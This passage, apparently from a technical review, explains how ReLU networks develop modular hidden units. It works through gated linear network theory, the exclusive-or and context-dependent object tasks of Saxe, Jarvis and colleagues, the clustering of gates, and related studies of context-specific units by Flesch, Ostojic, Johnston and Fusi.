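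So when Δ is above zero but below about 0.82, the network learns a nonlinear boundary even though a flat one would separate the classes. Suppose Δ = 0.5 and each group's weights point along the examples it has learned. The two-group solution outputs the third coordinate divided by Δ, while the four-group solution adds up one ReLU response per point. Both give the same outputs on the training data. But on the new input (1, 1, 0.5), the two-group solution outputs 1 and the four-group solution outputs about −0.56, because the first two coordinates match a point with target −1. Training speed therefore determines the network's outputs on new inputs.

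Saxe and colleagues had already tested the case Δ = 0, also with 128 hidden units. Over ten random starts, the ReLU networks' loss closely followed the curve for four pathways. The hidden units' input weights also fell into four types, so in this case there is direct evidence of the groups as well as a matching loss curve.

A loss curve alone is weaker evidence of which groups have formed. The formula ½(1 − ad/s)² applies to both gatings, so their curves have the same S-shaped fall and differ almost entirely in speed. Near the crossover, the speeds also match, so the two gatings can't be told apart by their loss. Jarvis and colleagues also chose the two candidate gatings by intuition, so a third might fit equally well.

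According to the account of early alignment, units that start with tiny weights and a positive output weight turn towards the peaks of G(u) = Σ yᵢ ReLU(u·xᵢ). When Δ is between 0 and √2, this function has exactly three peaks for the four points. One is at (0, 0, 1), where a unit is on for both positive points and G is 2Δ. The other two lie in the directions of the two positive points, where a unit is on for only one point and G is √(2 + Δ²). The peaks for units with negative output weights are the mirror image of these. Units cannot settle in a direction with any other combination of gates, so the only candidate groupings are one group per class and one group per point.

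Each peak is four times as high as its singular value, because G sums over the four examples while the correlations average over them. The crossover is therefore the value of Δ at which the peaks are equally high. When Δ is above √2, a unit that points toward one positive example is also on for the other, and the two separate peaks disappear. The data then satisfy the condition in Min and colleagues' theorem, under which every live unit ends up on for exactly one class.

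Between the two extremes, some units turn towards the lower peaks and grow more slowly. At Δ = 0.5, the products a in the slower groups grow by a factor of about 215,000 in the time those in the faster groups grow by a factor of 10⁸, so the slower groups add almost nothing to the output. At Δ = 1, the slower groups grow by a factor of about 8.5 million over the same period. Near the crossover, a real network is therefore likely to contain both kinds of group, even if its loss curve looks like that of a pure gating.

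### Where the theory needs help

The equations describe how pathways learn once the gates are known, but Saxe and colleagues had to supply the gates. Suitable gates always exist, because a gated network with the same layers as a ReLU network computes the same outputs if it copies the ReLU network's gates. Jarvis and colleagues call a gated network that imitates a ReLU network in this way a rectified linear network. They point out that it explains little if it has as many pathways as the original has units. The exclusive-or result is informative because two or four pathways account for 128 units. For less obvious cases, Jarvis and colleagues suggest clustering hidden units by their gates, which they tried on a task in which context changes an object's properties.

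A theory with fixed gates can still predict the loss curve even though gates flip during early alignment, because with tiny initial weights the flips end before the loss starts to fall.

The exact solution also requires mutual diagonalizability, which means that a pathway's input-output correlation and input correlation share the same directions. The four points satisfy this because of their symmetry. If the third coordinate of (−1, 1, Δ) were 2Δ, the input-output correlation of the positive class would still point along (0, 0, 1), but its input correlation would map that direction to one that also involves the first two coordinates. The pathway would then have to learn several directions at once, and the single-mode formula would no longer apply. Jarvis and colleagues derive equations for such cases using an extra matrix that relates the two sets of directions, but these equations have no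 simple solution.

The other assumption, aligned weights, is only approximately true of networks that start from small random weights. When Saxe and colleagues tested their formula on the routing task, it matched simulations exactly if the weights started out aligned, and approximated them well if the weights started small and random. Large initial weights break the assumption because they lead to lazy learning.

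### Units with separate gates

A ReLU unit uses the same weights w to decide whether it is on and to calculate its output. To study the two roles separately, *Decoupling Gating from Linearity* (Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) gave each unit a second set of weights, u. For an input x, this gated linear unit outputs w·x if u·x is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A small change to u almost never flips a gate, so the gradient with respect to u is zero and gradient descent cannot train it. Fiat and colleagues therefore chose u at random and left it fixed.

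With fixed gates and one hidden layer, fitting the data becomes linear regression. Each unit contributes a copy of the input, or zeros if its gate is closed, and training only has to find one weight for each number. Fiat and colleagues prove that such a network needs about m/d units, up to a logarithmic factor, to memorize m random examples with d inputs each. In their experiments, ReLU networks also needed about m/d units.

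When the networks were too small to memorize everything, a gated network needed up to twice as many units to match a ReLU network. ReLU networks did slightly better on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. Neither kind of network did better than chance on parity, even after training on 50,000 examples. Parity is an extension of exclusive-or in which the label depends on whether the number of −1s among 100 inputs is even or odd.

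Networks with random gates can therefore be fairly accurate, so a ReLU network's accuracy is not evidence that its units have formed modules. Lippl, Abbott and Chung (2022), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Generalized Gated Linear Networks*, tested whether learned gates improve on random ones. They trained ReLU networks with 10 to 100 hidden units to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, then copied the final gates and froze them. They calculated the solution that the remaining weights should approach if trained indefinitely, both with these gates and with random ones.

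The learned gates gave better accuracy on new images, and the individual predictions agreed more often with those of the original ReLU network, though many still differed. Lippl and colleagues suggest that this may be because the ReLU network had not trained long enough to reach the limit, or because it learns its gates and linear weights together.

Useful gates can come from sources other than a trained ReLU network. *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks* (2022) compares random gates with gates from a clustering of unlabelled MNIST images, and reports that the clustered gates approached the accuracy of a ReLU network with far fewer gates. The arrangement of the images alone therefore contains some of the information needed to choose good gates.

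### Watching gates move

Researchers can train gates directly by putting them in a separate network. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (2020) describes a design in which a feature network produces the gates and a value network of the same shape uses them. The feature network can be trainable or frozen, so researchers can compare learned gates with fixed ones. The trainable version replaces the sharp on/off step with a smooth one so that gradients can reach the feature network.

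In *Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function*, Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025) use a similar pair of networks but make the gating network linear, and call the design a deep linearly gated network. Because the gating network is linear, every gate, even in a deep layer, flips at a flat boundary in the input space. In a deep ReLU network, the boundaries bend wherever an earlier gate flips, which makes them much harder to track.

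They trained it on 30,000 points with 100 coordinates each. The labels came from a decision tree with 15 flat boundaries. Labeling a point takes up to four tests in a row, each of which checks which side of one boundary the point is on. The first test is uninformative by itself, since each side of its boundary contains about as many positive as negative points. In exclusive-or, too, the sign of the first input doesn't help to predict the target until the second is known.

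The network had four layers of 20 gates, so it had 80 boundaries of its own. Banerjee and colleagues measured the distance between two boundaries as the distance between the unit vectors perpendicular to them, ignoring sign. For two random boundaries in 100 dimensions, this distance is usually close to √2, or 1.41. Before training, the gate nearest to each of the tree's 15 boundaries was 1.17 to 1.28 away. After training, the nearest was 0.05 to 0.10 away. Thirteen of the 80 gates ended up within 0.3 of the tree's first boundary, more than for any other boundary.

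Banerjee and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that places where the label changes attract gates, and do so more strongly when the change extends over a larger part of the input space. This would explain the cluster at the first boundary, which divides all the data, whereas each of the last eight divides only an eighth of it.

The four-group solution to exclusive-or doesn't quite fit this pattern. At Δ = 0, a unit that points along (1, 1) switches off where the two inputs add up to zero. This boundary runs through the two points with the opposite label, whereas a decision tree for the task would split the plane along the axes. Moving a ReLU unit's gate also changes its output for every input that keeps the unit on, so the best boundary depends on both the gating and the output. A deep linearly gated network doesn't have this constraint, because its gates and values have separate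 weights and each combination of open gates adds only a fixed number to the output.

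## Objects whose properties depend on context: modules shared between contexts

The exclusive-or task has only four examples, so its possible groupings are easy to guess. The main experiment of Jarvis and colleagues has 24 examples, and an object's properties depend partly on a context. The trained network behaved as if it had one group of hidden units that was on in every context and three groups that were each on in two of the three contexts, rather than a separate group for each context.

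### Eight objects in three contexts

The network receives an object and a context as one-hot vectors, which are lists with a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else. The first eight positions stand for the objects and the next three for the contexts. For example, the third object in the second context has ones in positions 3 and 10. Every object appears in every context, which gives the 24 examples.

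The outputs are properties, arranged in four blocks. The first block is the same in all contexts. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) name some of its properties in an earlier account of the experiment, *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development*. All eight objects are alive, only the animals can move and only the birds have feathers, so the properties form a tree with general ones at the top. Each of the other blocks belongs to one context, and its properties should all be zero in the other two contexts. These blocks broadly follow the same tree but differ in detail, so two objects can be more alike in one context than in another.

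A linear map can produce the first block, but it fails on the others for the same reason as on exclusive-or. Suppose the contexts are A, B and C, and object 1 has a property only in context A, while object 2 never has it. The inputs (1, A) and (2, B) add up to the same vector as (2, A) and (1, B), so a linear map must give both pairs the same total output, but the targets add up to 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

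The network had one hidden layer of 700 ReLU units and a linear output layer. Its initial weights had a scale of 10⁻⁷. It trained on the squared error for 8,000 epochs (passes through the data), using all 24 examples at every step. Nothing in the loss encouraged units to specialize by context.

In the 2024 experiment, the loss fell to zero in sudden drops, each smaller than the last. The network learned broad distinctions before fine ones, so after 1,500 epochs it still attributed some properties too widely, such as flight to all birds. In another test, the network learned one new property of the first object in each context. It extended the property to other objects in that context, and more strongly to those that resembled the first object.

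### A gated network that copies a ReLU network

To find out which groups of units produced this behaviour, Jarvis and colleagues looked for a rectified linear network that imitates the ReLU network, meaning that the two give equal outputs on every training example at every moment of training. If both networks start with the same weights, copying every unit's gates at each step always achieves this, because the gradients then match as well as the outputs.

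Such a copy has 700 separately gated units and explains little, so the aim is to find a few gate patterns that are enough. The resulting network's weights don't have to match the ReLU network's unit by unit, but each pathway needs at least as many units as the rank of the map it must learn. Jarvis and colleagues gave each pathway 100 units.

### Four modules, none of them for a single context

Four pathways were enough to imitate the ReLU network. The table shows their gates, which are the same for all eight objects and don't change during training. The labels follow Saxe's lecture slides, *Models of representation learning dynamics* (2025).

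| Module | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A/B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A/C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B/C | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The shared module receives both the object and the context. It uses the context as an ordinary input, much like a bias, rather than for gating. The other three modules receive only the object. All four connect to every output, including the outputs for properties of contexts in which they are off.

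The evidence is stronger here than for the exclusive-or task with a gap between the classes, where only the loss curves matched. The gated network's loss again closely followed the ReLU network's, and Jarvis and colleagues also found that the two networks' sample outputs agreed during training. They then mapped each network's hidden activity using multidimensional scaling, which places inputs with similar hidden activity close together. The two networks' maps were nearly identical throughout training. A gated network with a shared module and one module per context did not reproduce the ReLU network's loss curve.

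Jarvis and colleagues conclude that the ReLU network has no context-specific units. Its units have mixed selectivity, since most of the information about context is in which combination of groups is on. They call this selectivity structured because the combinations follow a simple rule. In experiments with other tasks, some units do serve a single context.

### How the modules cancel one another's errors

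A module that is on in contexts A and B produces the same output for an object in both, even for properties that the object has only in A. Other modules have to correct for this. Suppose four of the objects are animals and four are plants, and only the animals have a certain property, and only in context A.

The shared module can only add an effect of the object to an effect of the context. Its best fit is therefore the object's average target plus the context's average target, minus the overall average. For an animal in context A, this is 1/3 + 1/2 − 1/6 = 2/3. The context modules have to supply the rest, and with the gates above there is only one way for them to do it:

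| Contribution for an animal | Context A | Context B | Context C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A/B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A/C | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| B/C | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For a plant, the context modules' contributions have the opposite signs. The shared module contributes 1/3 in context A and −1/6 in the other two, so the total is zero in every context.

The B/C module makes the largest context contribution to this property, although it is off in the only context where any object has the property. It cancels what the other modules add in contexts B and C. We would miss this effect if we labelled the module only by the contexts that switch it on.

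Ablation could also wrongly suggest that contexts A and C each have a module of their own. Removing the A/B module disrupts A and B but spares C, while removing the B/C module disrupts B and C but spares A, so A and C pass the test of double dissociation. Each is spared because the removed module is already off in that context, as in the four-unit example. The disruption shows only that A and C each need a module that the other doesn't use.

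The context weights that compute a ReLU unit's gate also add to its output, a complication that the gated network avoids. The units in a group can cancel this addition. For example, two units can both have context weights of 1 for A and B and −1 for C. The first has object weights of ½ for animals and −½ for plants, and the second has the reverse. In contexts A and B, the first unit's sum is 1.5 for animals and 0.5 for plants, and the second's is 0.5 for animals and 1.5 for plants. Both units are off in C. Output weights of 1/6 and −1/6 cancel the context's contribution, so the pair contributes 1/6 for animals and −1/6 for plants, as the A/B module must.

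### Why shared modules learn fastest

Modules that are each active in a single context could also solve the task, and they wouldn't need to correct one another's outputs. Jarvis and colleagues attribute the sharing of modules to learning speed. A module that is on in more contexts can learn from more examples, so reusing the same units, which they call node reuse, reduces the loss sooner.

The effect on one distinction between objects, such as animals versus plants, is easiest to calculate if all blocks have the same structure. For a module that is on in m contexts, the shared block contributes to the module's input-output correlation in all m contexts, and each of the m matching context blocks contributes in only one. If one block in one context has strength 1, the total strength is √(m² + m). This is 3.46 for m = 3, 2.45 for m = 2 and 1.41 for m = 1, so the module shared by all three contexts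 learns the distinction first.

For every object and property, the remaining error adds up to zero over the three contexts, because otherwise the shared module could still improve its fit. In the example, the errors for an animal are 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The sum over A and B is therefore the negative of the error in C, so the A/B module and a module for C alone have equal and opposite correlations with the remaining error. Their singular values are both 0.82 in the units above, so neither would learn faster on this error alone.

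After the shared module finishes, two-context and one-context modules grow at the same rate, so their earlier growth probably determines which of them fit the remaining error. Until then, all the modules grow, and those that are on in more contexts grow faster. If the shared module has to grow by a factor of 10⁸, a two-context module grows by a factor of about 450,000 in the same time and a one-context module by about 1,800. The two-context modules then fit the remaining error while the one-context modules are still too small to matter.

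This agrees with a simulation in which Jarvis and colleagues trained the shared module together with all six possible context modules, three for pairs of contexts and three for single contexts. The single-context modules stayed inactive. However, the calculation takes the gates as given, so it can explain why one gated network learns faster than another, but not how the ReLU units come to have those gates.

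### How far the uniqueness proof goes

Jarvis and colleagues argue that no other set of modules produces the same loss curve. Their Lemma 4.1 restricts the gates a hidden unit can have, and Proposition 4.2 compares the learning speeds of the arrangements that remain.

The lemma concerns two objects, 1 and 2, and two contexts, A and B. Without a bias, a unit's sum is its weight for the object plus its weight for the context. Suppose the unit is on for (1, B) and (2, A) but off for (1, A) and (2, B). Then the first two sums add up to a positive number and the last two do not. This is a contradiction, because both totals consist of the same four weights. So a unit cannot follow this pattern, which is the exclusive-or of object and context.

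The lemma states that a unit's gate must either depend only on the context or be open for just one example. It excludes gates that depend only on the object, because units with such gates respond in every context and so cannot distinguish between contexts. But this shows only that a network cannot rely on such units alone, and it could still contain some of them.

The proof also omits a case. If a unit has a weight of 1 for object 1 and context A and a weight of 0 for object 2 and context B, its sums are 2, 1, 1 and 0. It is on for three of the four examples, a pattern that is not on the lemma's list. With two objects and two contexts, a unit can have 14 of the 16 gate patterns. With eight objects and three contexts, it can have 354,106 of about 16.8 million, but the lemma allows only 32, of which eight depend on the context and 24 single out one example.

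Proposition 4.2 then compares speeds in four steps:

1. Removing an input or an output from a module's data cannot increase the largest singular value of its input-output correlation. This value is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector of length 1. With fewer inputs there are fewer vectors to choose from, and with fewer outputs the stretched vector can only get shorter. Modules connected to all the inputs and outputs are therefore at least as fast as modules connected to some of them.
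2. If no input or target is negative, removing an example cannot increase this value either, because the examples reinforce one another. The always-on module is therefore the fastest at the start.
3. Once that module has finished, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the context inputs. A module for a single example can then learn only from its object input, so it is equivalent to a one-context module with the other objects removed. By step 1, it cannot be faster than the full one-context module.
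4. This leaves modules for one context and modules for two. Jarvis and colleagues simulate both arrangements and find that the two-context modules learn faster and match the ReLU network's loss.

The first three steps are mathematical arguments, but the choice between one and two contexts depends on the simulation. Steps 1 and 3 show only that the alternatives are no faster, so they could be equally fast, while uniqueness requires them to be slower. All four steps assume, as the exclusive-or analysis did, that the weights are aligned and the correlations are mutually diagonalizable. They also treat the shared module as finished before the context modules begin to matter.

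So only the four-module arrangement matches among those compared, but the proof does not rule out every other gating that a ReLU network could use. Saxe also lists conditions for the equations to describe a ReLU network exactly: the gates must match the units' activity, the same examples must always switch on a given unit, and the weights must start out aligned with the modes of the data. He notes that networks with small random weights often, but not always, come close.

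### Four and five contexts

In a second set of experiments, Jarvis and colleagues used three, four and five contexts and gave every block the same tree structure. In each case, the matching gated network had one module that was always on and, for each context, one module that was on in all the other contexts. The units therefore become less selective as contexts are added. With five contexts, five of the six modules are each on in four contexts.

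The remaining error alone would not predict this. With four contexts, modules that are on in two contexts correlate more strongly with the remaining error than modules that are on in three (1 compared with 0.87, in the same units as before), but the head start reverses this order. The table gives the time a context module needs to learn one distinction between objects, relative to the fastest module for the same task. The times are calculated as above, for very small initial weights.

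| Module is on in | Three contexts in the task | Four contexts in the task | Five contexts in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 context | 1.57 | 2.09 | 2.61 |
| 2 contexts | 1 | 1.40 | 1.77 |
| 3 contexts | always on | 1 | 1.34 |
| 4 contexts | – | always on | 1 |

In all three tasks, the fastest context modules are those that are on in all contexts but one, as in the experiments.

The identical blocks also make it possible to solve the modules' learning curves exactly. With C contexts, the strength B of one mode in a context module follows

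τ dB/dt = 2B [S − BD/(C − 1)]

where S and D are the mode's strengths in the module's input-output and input correlations. This is the equation for a single pathway from the exclusive-or task, except that D is divided by C − 1. The mode starts to grow at the same rate as it would alone but levels off at (C − 1)S/D instead of S/D.

The modules become stronger because they partly cancel one another. In the three-context example, if the A/B module were the only context module, it would learn a contribution of 1/12 for animals, the average of the errors 1/3 and −1/6. But in context B, the B/C module contributes −1/3, so the A/B module has to grow to 1/6, twice the value it would have reached alone. With five contexts, each module has to reach four times the value it would have reached alone.

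The calculated loss curves matched those of both the gated and the ReLU networks, but these tasks are more regular than the main experiment's. When the context blocks have different structures, the modes of different modules no longer align, and Jarvis and colleagues have to solve the reduced equations numerically.

### A second hidden layer

Jarvis and colleagues also added a second hidden layer of ReLU units to the three-context network. In the gated network that imitated it, every first-layer unit was on for all inputs, so all contexts shared the whole layer. Jarvis and colleagues interpret this as a stronger tendency towards node reuse. The second layer had the same four modules as before, one always on and three on in two contexts each.

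A second layer could allow gates that a single layer cannot produce, including the crossed pattern, but only if some first-layer units switch off for some inputs. A first layer that is on for every input is just a linear map. The sums in the second layer are then linear functions of the original input, as they would be with only one hidden layer, so the crossed pattern is still impossible.

The match is also looser than with one layer. Across 100 runs, both kinds of network learned at varying times, because their weights lined up with the modes of the data sooner in some runs than in others. Jarvis and colleagues therefore compared the run closest to the average for each kind. The loss curves of these two runs agreed closely, and their outputs agreed on the plateaus between drops in the loss. The shared module lined up at around epoch 500, but the context modules appeared only around epoch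 12,000. Some runs of both kinds failed to learn the ideal features exactly.

### Dependence on the initial weights

The explanation from learning speed assumes that a unit's input and output weights start out equally strong. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*. For a linear pathway with one hidden unit, they define the imbalance λ as the squared output weight minus the squared length of the input weight vector, and λ stays constant during training. The learning speed depends on k = √(4s² + λ²d²), where s and d are the singular values of the input-output and input correlations. When λ = 0, k equals 2s, the growth rate in the exclusive-or analysis. When d = 1 and λ = 2s, k is about 41 percent larger.

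In a network with two such units, the one with the larger imbalance can learn the whole task before the other starts learning. This is how Wang's favoured unit took over a feature from seven others. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues also report that a ReLU network concentrated each feature in few units, while a network with a sigmoid-like activation function spread its features out. Earlier work had led researchers to expect the reverse. In another experiment, they tested variational autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it. Initial weights with a smaller gain (a scaling factor) gave hidden units that separated the underlying features more cleanly, with about the same reconstruction error.

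Specialization here means that one unit carries a feature by itself, whatever the context, so these results don't contradict the four-module arrangement. But they show that the correlations in the data determine which group is fastest only if the groups start from equal initial conditions. A large enough initial imbalance in the single-context units might offset the advantage of the two-context units.

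### Finding the modules by clustering gates

The modules in these experiments do not have to come from guesswork. Jarvis and colleagues describe a preliminary algorithm that looks for them in the ReLU network's own gates:

1. Train the ReLU network from small random weights.
2. Every 100 epochs, record the gate of every hidden unit for every example. Each unit gives one row of zeros and ones, with 24 entries in the three-context task.
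3. Repeat the training several times from new random weights, because the same module can consist of different units in different runs.
4. Stack all the rows into one table. A unit recorded at two different times counts as two rows. With 700 units and 8,000 epochs, each training run adds 56,000 rows.
5. Group the rows with k-means clustering. This method assigns each row to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its rows and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
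6. Use the k centres as gate patterns for a gated network, train it and measure how much its outputs differ from the ReLU network's.
7. Repeat steps 5 and 6 for different values of k, and choose the point beyond which additional clusters reduce the error very little. This bend in the curve is called the elbow.

Recording gates throughout training helps the algorithm detect groups that are clearest early in training. The always-on module appeared for every k tested, which Jarvis and colleagues attribute to its emerging early.

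With k = 2, the algorithm returned the always-on module and a module that was off in the first context and on in the other two. With k = 3, it began to separate the other two-context modules, but one centre still represented both the always-on units and those that were on only in the first and third contexts. Its values for the second context were therefore between 0 and 1. If three quarters of the rows in such a cluster came from always-on units, these values would be 0.75. Each gate is either open or closed, so intermediate values suggest that a cluster contains more than one kind of unit. With k = 4, the algorithm returned the gate patterns of the four modules, and the elbow was also at 4.

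This result supports the four-module arrangement without relying on the uniqueness proof, because it comes from the gates of the ReLU network itself. It is less certain for rare units. K-means weights each row equally, so it could merge a small group of context-specific units into a larger cluster and barely change that cluster's centre. Intermediate values can also arise when a unit changes its gates during training. Its rows then no longer match, so averaging them gives intermediate values even if all the units in the cluster behave in the same way.

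The elbow is an unreliable way to choose the number of clusters, k, in ordinary clustering. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, notes that the distance between points and their centres shrinks as k grows even if the data contain no clusters. In his examples, evenly spread points produced much the same curve as three well-separated clusters. The bend can also appear to move when the scale of the axes or the range of k changes. On data with 25 clusters, several automatic elbow rules gave answers from 3 to 38. The variance ratio criterion, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them and adjusts for k, gave the correct number.

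This problem affects Jarvis and colleagues less because their curve measures how well the gated network imitates the ReLU network, not how tightly the rows cluster. A perfect imitation has an error of zero, so the error at k = 4 can be interpreted even if the curve has no visible bend. But a gated network with more patterns than necessary can still imitate the ReLU network well, so the error can show that there are too few clusters but is less useful for detecting too many. Comparing the centres across separate training runs would provide an additional check, since modules that depend on the task should reappear, unlike arbitrary subdivisions.

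## Two rules for the same stimulus: when each context gets its own units

In the object task, the network behaved as if every group of hidden units served at least two of the three contexts. In networks trained on a simpler task, some units often serve only one context. Each stimulus in the simpler task has two features, and a context cue determines which one decides the answer. For example, a person might sort the same fruit by shape in one context and by size in another.

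Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, trained networks on images of a blurred blob. The blob can be in any of five horizontal positions x and five vertical positions y, both numbered here from −2 to 2. The network must output x in context A and y in context B. Each network has 25 pixel inputs, two context inputs (1 for the current context and 0 for the other), 100 hidden ReLU units and one linear output.

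As in Saxe and colleagues' two-input example, the best linear map outputs the average, (x + y)/2, in both contexts. This gets about 70 percent of the answers right if only the sign counts.

### How a context cue switches a unit off

Suppose a hidden unit receives x with a weight of 1, context A with a weight of 3 and context B with a weight of −3. In context A its sum is x + 3, which is between 1 and 5, so the unit is on for every stimulus. In context B its sum is x − 3, which is between −5 and −1. The ReLU turns all these negative sums into zero, so x has no effect on the unit's output.

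A second unit with a weight of −1 for x and the same context weights outputs 3 − x in context A. Half the difference between the two outputs is x, because the 3s cancel. Two more units, with the context weights reversed, do the same for y. The table shows the activity of all four when x = 2 and y = −1.

| Unit | Stimulus weight | Weights for contexts A and B | Output weight | Activity in A | Activity in B |
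|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for x | 3, −3 | ½ | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 for x | 3, −3 | −½ | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 for y | −3, 3 | ½ | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 for y | −3, 3 | −½ | 0 | 4 |

The network correctly outputs 2 in context A and −1 in context B. The irrelevant feature doesn't affect the output because it reaches only units that are off. Flesch and colleagues proposed this mechanism, in which each unit's two context weights are anticorrelated. An older model of cognitive control had similar gates, but its designers set them by hand.

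### From large and small initial weights

To test the idea, Flesch and colleagues varied the scale of the initial input weights from 0.01 to 3 and trained 30 networks at each scale. The largest weights led to lazy learning. These networks learned up to ten times faster, but their hidden layers kept both features in both contexts. Nine principal components (the directions in which activity varies most) covered 95 percent of the variance, and the networks needed eight of them to stay accurate.

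The smallest weights led to rich learning, which compressed the irrelevant feature in each context. Six components accounted for 95 percent of the variance, and three were enough for full accuracy. These networks were also more robust to noise in the images.

Up to about 60 percent of the hidden units in the rich networks responded in only one context, outputting zero for every stimulus in the other. These units mostly received the relevant feature, and their context weights became anticorrelated during training. About 35 percent of the active units responded in both contexts and followed the compromise rule. Their two context weights had agreed from the start, so the random initial signs probably determine which kind each unit becomes.

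Silencing the units that responded in both contexts did not reduce accuracy. Silencing the single-context units reduced it to about 70 percent, the accuracy of the compromise rule, and the errors occurred on stimuli whose two features required different answers. Silencing the units for one context reduced accuracy only in that context, but the gating guarantees this result, since those units are already off in the other context. In the lazy networks, accuracy depended little on which kind of unit was silenced.

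Networks that started with large weights also moved towards the rich solution when training included a penalty on large weights. Changing the learning rate tenfold did not remove the difference between the two regimes.

Flesch and colleagues also scanned the brains of people who judged pictures of trees by their leaves in one context and by their branches in the other. Activity in prefrontal, cingulate and parietal regions, but not in early visual areas, resembled that of the rich networks, with the irrelevant feature compressed. Scans pool many neurons, so they can't show whether single neurons specialize. Recordings from monkeys that judged the colour or motion of dots can show this. In one monkey, about 65 percent of the responsive neurons were selective for colour in the colour task or for motion in the motion task. Most of these preferred colour, and the second monkey's neurons mainly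 followed colour in both tasks. The single-neuron evidence therefore comes largely from one animal, and the recordings don't measure the context weights that the mechanism depends on.

### Groups that appear only in the weights

In the lazy networks, the stimulus weights stay close to their random initial values, so a typical unit responds to a mixture of x and y. Ostojic and Fusi (2023) argue in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* that these networks still contain modules. The context inputs make some units more active in context A and others more active in context B. A unit's output weight correlates with its weight for x in the units that are more active in A, and with its weight for y in those that are more active in B.

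For example, four units could have the weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) for x and y, with a strong context input that keeps them all on in context A and off in context B. Their output weights are ¼, ¼, −¼ and −¼, matching the signs of their weights for x. The four contributions add up to x because the y terms and the context terms cancel. Another four units with the same stimulus weights, switched on in context B, produce y if their output weights are ¼, −¼, ¼ and −¼.

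Every combination of feature preferences in one group also occurs in the other, so the groups look the same to someone who measures only how units respond to the two features. The correlation between input and output weights shows which group passes on x. According to Ostojic and Fusi, the task requires this correlation, whereas separate feature preferences depend on how the network was trained. Finding no selective units is therefore weak evidence against modules.

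### Explicit and implicit modules

*Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) focuses on the form of the input. Its stimuli had seven binary features, three relevant and four irrelevant, and a cue for one of two contexts. The network had 600 inputs, 200 hidden ReLU units and an output for each of up to 20 classification tasks. Each task used one random linear rule in context A and another in context B.

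In the low-dimensional version, every variable had its own direction, and the input was the sum of these. In the high-dimensional version, every combination of values had its own direction, so two stimuli that differed in one feature were no more alike than two that differed in all of them. Mixing the two versions in different proportions gave intermediate inputs.

Johnston and Fusi call a module explicit if it consists of separate units. They measured explicit modularity as the share of hidden units whose average activity was below 0.01 in all but one context. The share reached roughly 0.3 with low-dimensional inputs and fell to about zero with high-dimensional ones. The number of tasks had little effect on the share.

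A module is implicit if it shares its units with other modules but has its own set of directions in their activity. Suppose the activity of two units varies along (1, 1) in context A and along (1, −1) in context B. Both units are active in both contexts, but the directions are orthogonal, so changes in one context have no component along the other context's direction. Saha and colleagues found such modules in recurrent networks, including one trained on the colour and motion task.

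To detect implicit modules, Johnston and Fusi split the stimuli by context and measured how much the two sets of activity directions overlapped, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. They repeated this for every other variable, and defined subspace specialization as

s = max(0, log(average overlap for other variables / average overlap for contexts))

The comparison is necessary because, in a completely unstructured hidden layer, splitting by any variable gives separate directions. If the overlap is 0.8 for the other variables and 0.4 for the contexts, s is log 2, or about 0.69. Explicit modules always give a positive s, but s was also positive for high-dimensional inputs once the network had enough tasks to learn. Only networks with high-dimensional inputs and few tasks had neither kind of module.

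### Why the input matters

With low-dimensional inputs, a linear map cannot solve most of these tasks, so the hidden units have to divide the stimuli into groups that a linear map can handle. Dividing them by context always works, but a single task may allow other divisions. If the answer is feature 1 in context A and feature 2 in context B, the network could divide the stimuli by the value of feature 1, since a linear rule is then enough for each half. Adding a second task that uses feature 3 in context A and feature 2 in context B rules this out. In a simplified calculation with three relevant features, Johnston and Fusi's formula gives an average of two alternatives to the context split for one task, but only about 0.05 for ten tasks.

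With high-dimensional inputs, the network doesn't need separate units for each context. Each combination of features and context has its own direction, so a linear map can produce the right output for each one.

For inputs that mix low- and high-dimensional parts, Johnston and Fusi expected the outcome to depend on which part the network learns from faster. To compare the two, they trained separate networks on each part alone. Explicit modules began to disappear at about the mixture where networks learned faster from the high-dimensional part. Removing irrelevant features made this happen sooner, as expected, because it leaves fewer combinations to learn. The initial weights mattered less here than in the blob task. Raising their standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.8 moved the transition but did not change the overall pattern.

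Johnston and Fusi's 2026 revision, *When and why modular representations emerge*, extends the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex tasks more generally. It still restricts its claim about local modules to low-dimensional inputs.

A theory by Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, also points to the input. It covers stimuli with two binary features, such as shape and colour. The question is whether a network represents the difference between squares and circles in the same way for red and blue objects. Yang and colleagues measure this as the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and call it abstraction. They describe inputs and targets by ratios νₓ and νᵧ, which compare the strength of the interaction between shape and colour with the strength of shape alone. In a linear network, abstraction ends at

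(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If the targets contain no interaction, νᵧ is zero and abstraction in the linear network is 1 for any input. In a very wide ReLU network with the same targets, abstraction is 1 only if νₓ is at most 1. By the paper's formula, it falls to 0 when νₓ is about 3.5 and approaches −1 as νₓ grows further. The ReLU network is therefore more sensitive than the linear one to the geometry of the input and less sensitive to the geometry of the targets.

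This supports the general point but doesn't explain why explicit modules disappear. For any two features, Johnston and Fusi's inputs range from νₓ = 0 to νₓ = 1, and the theory predicts full abstraction throughout that range if the targets have no interactions. The theory also assumes that the output weights are optimal at every moment, and it measures activity before the ReLU.

### Why the object task gave a different answer

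The three experiments differ in several ways at once:

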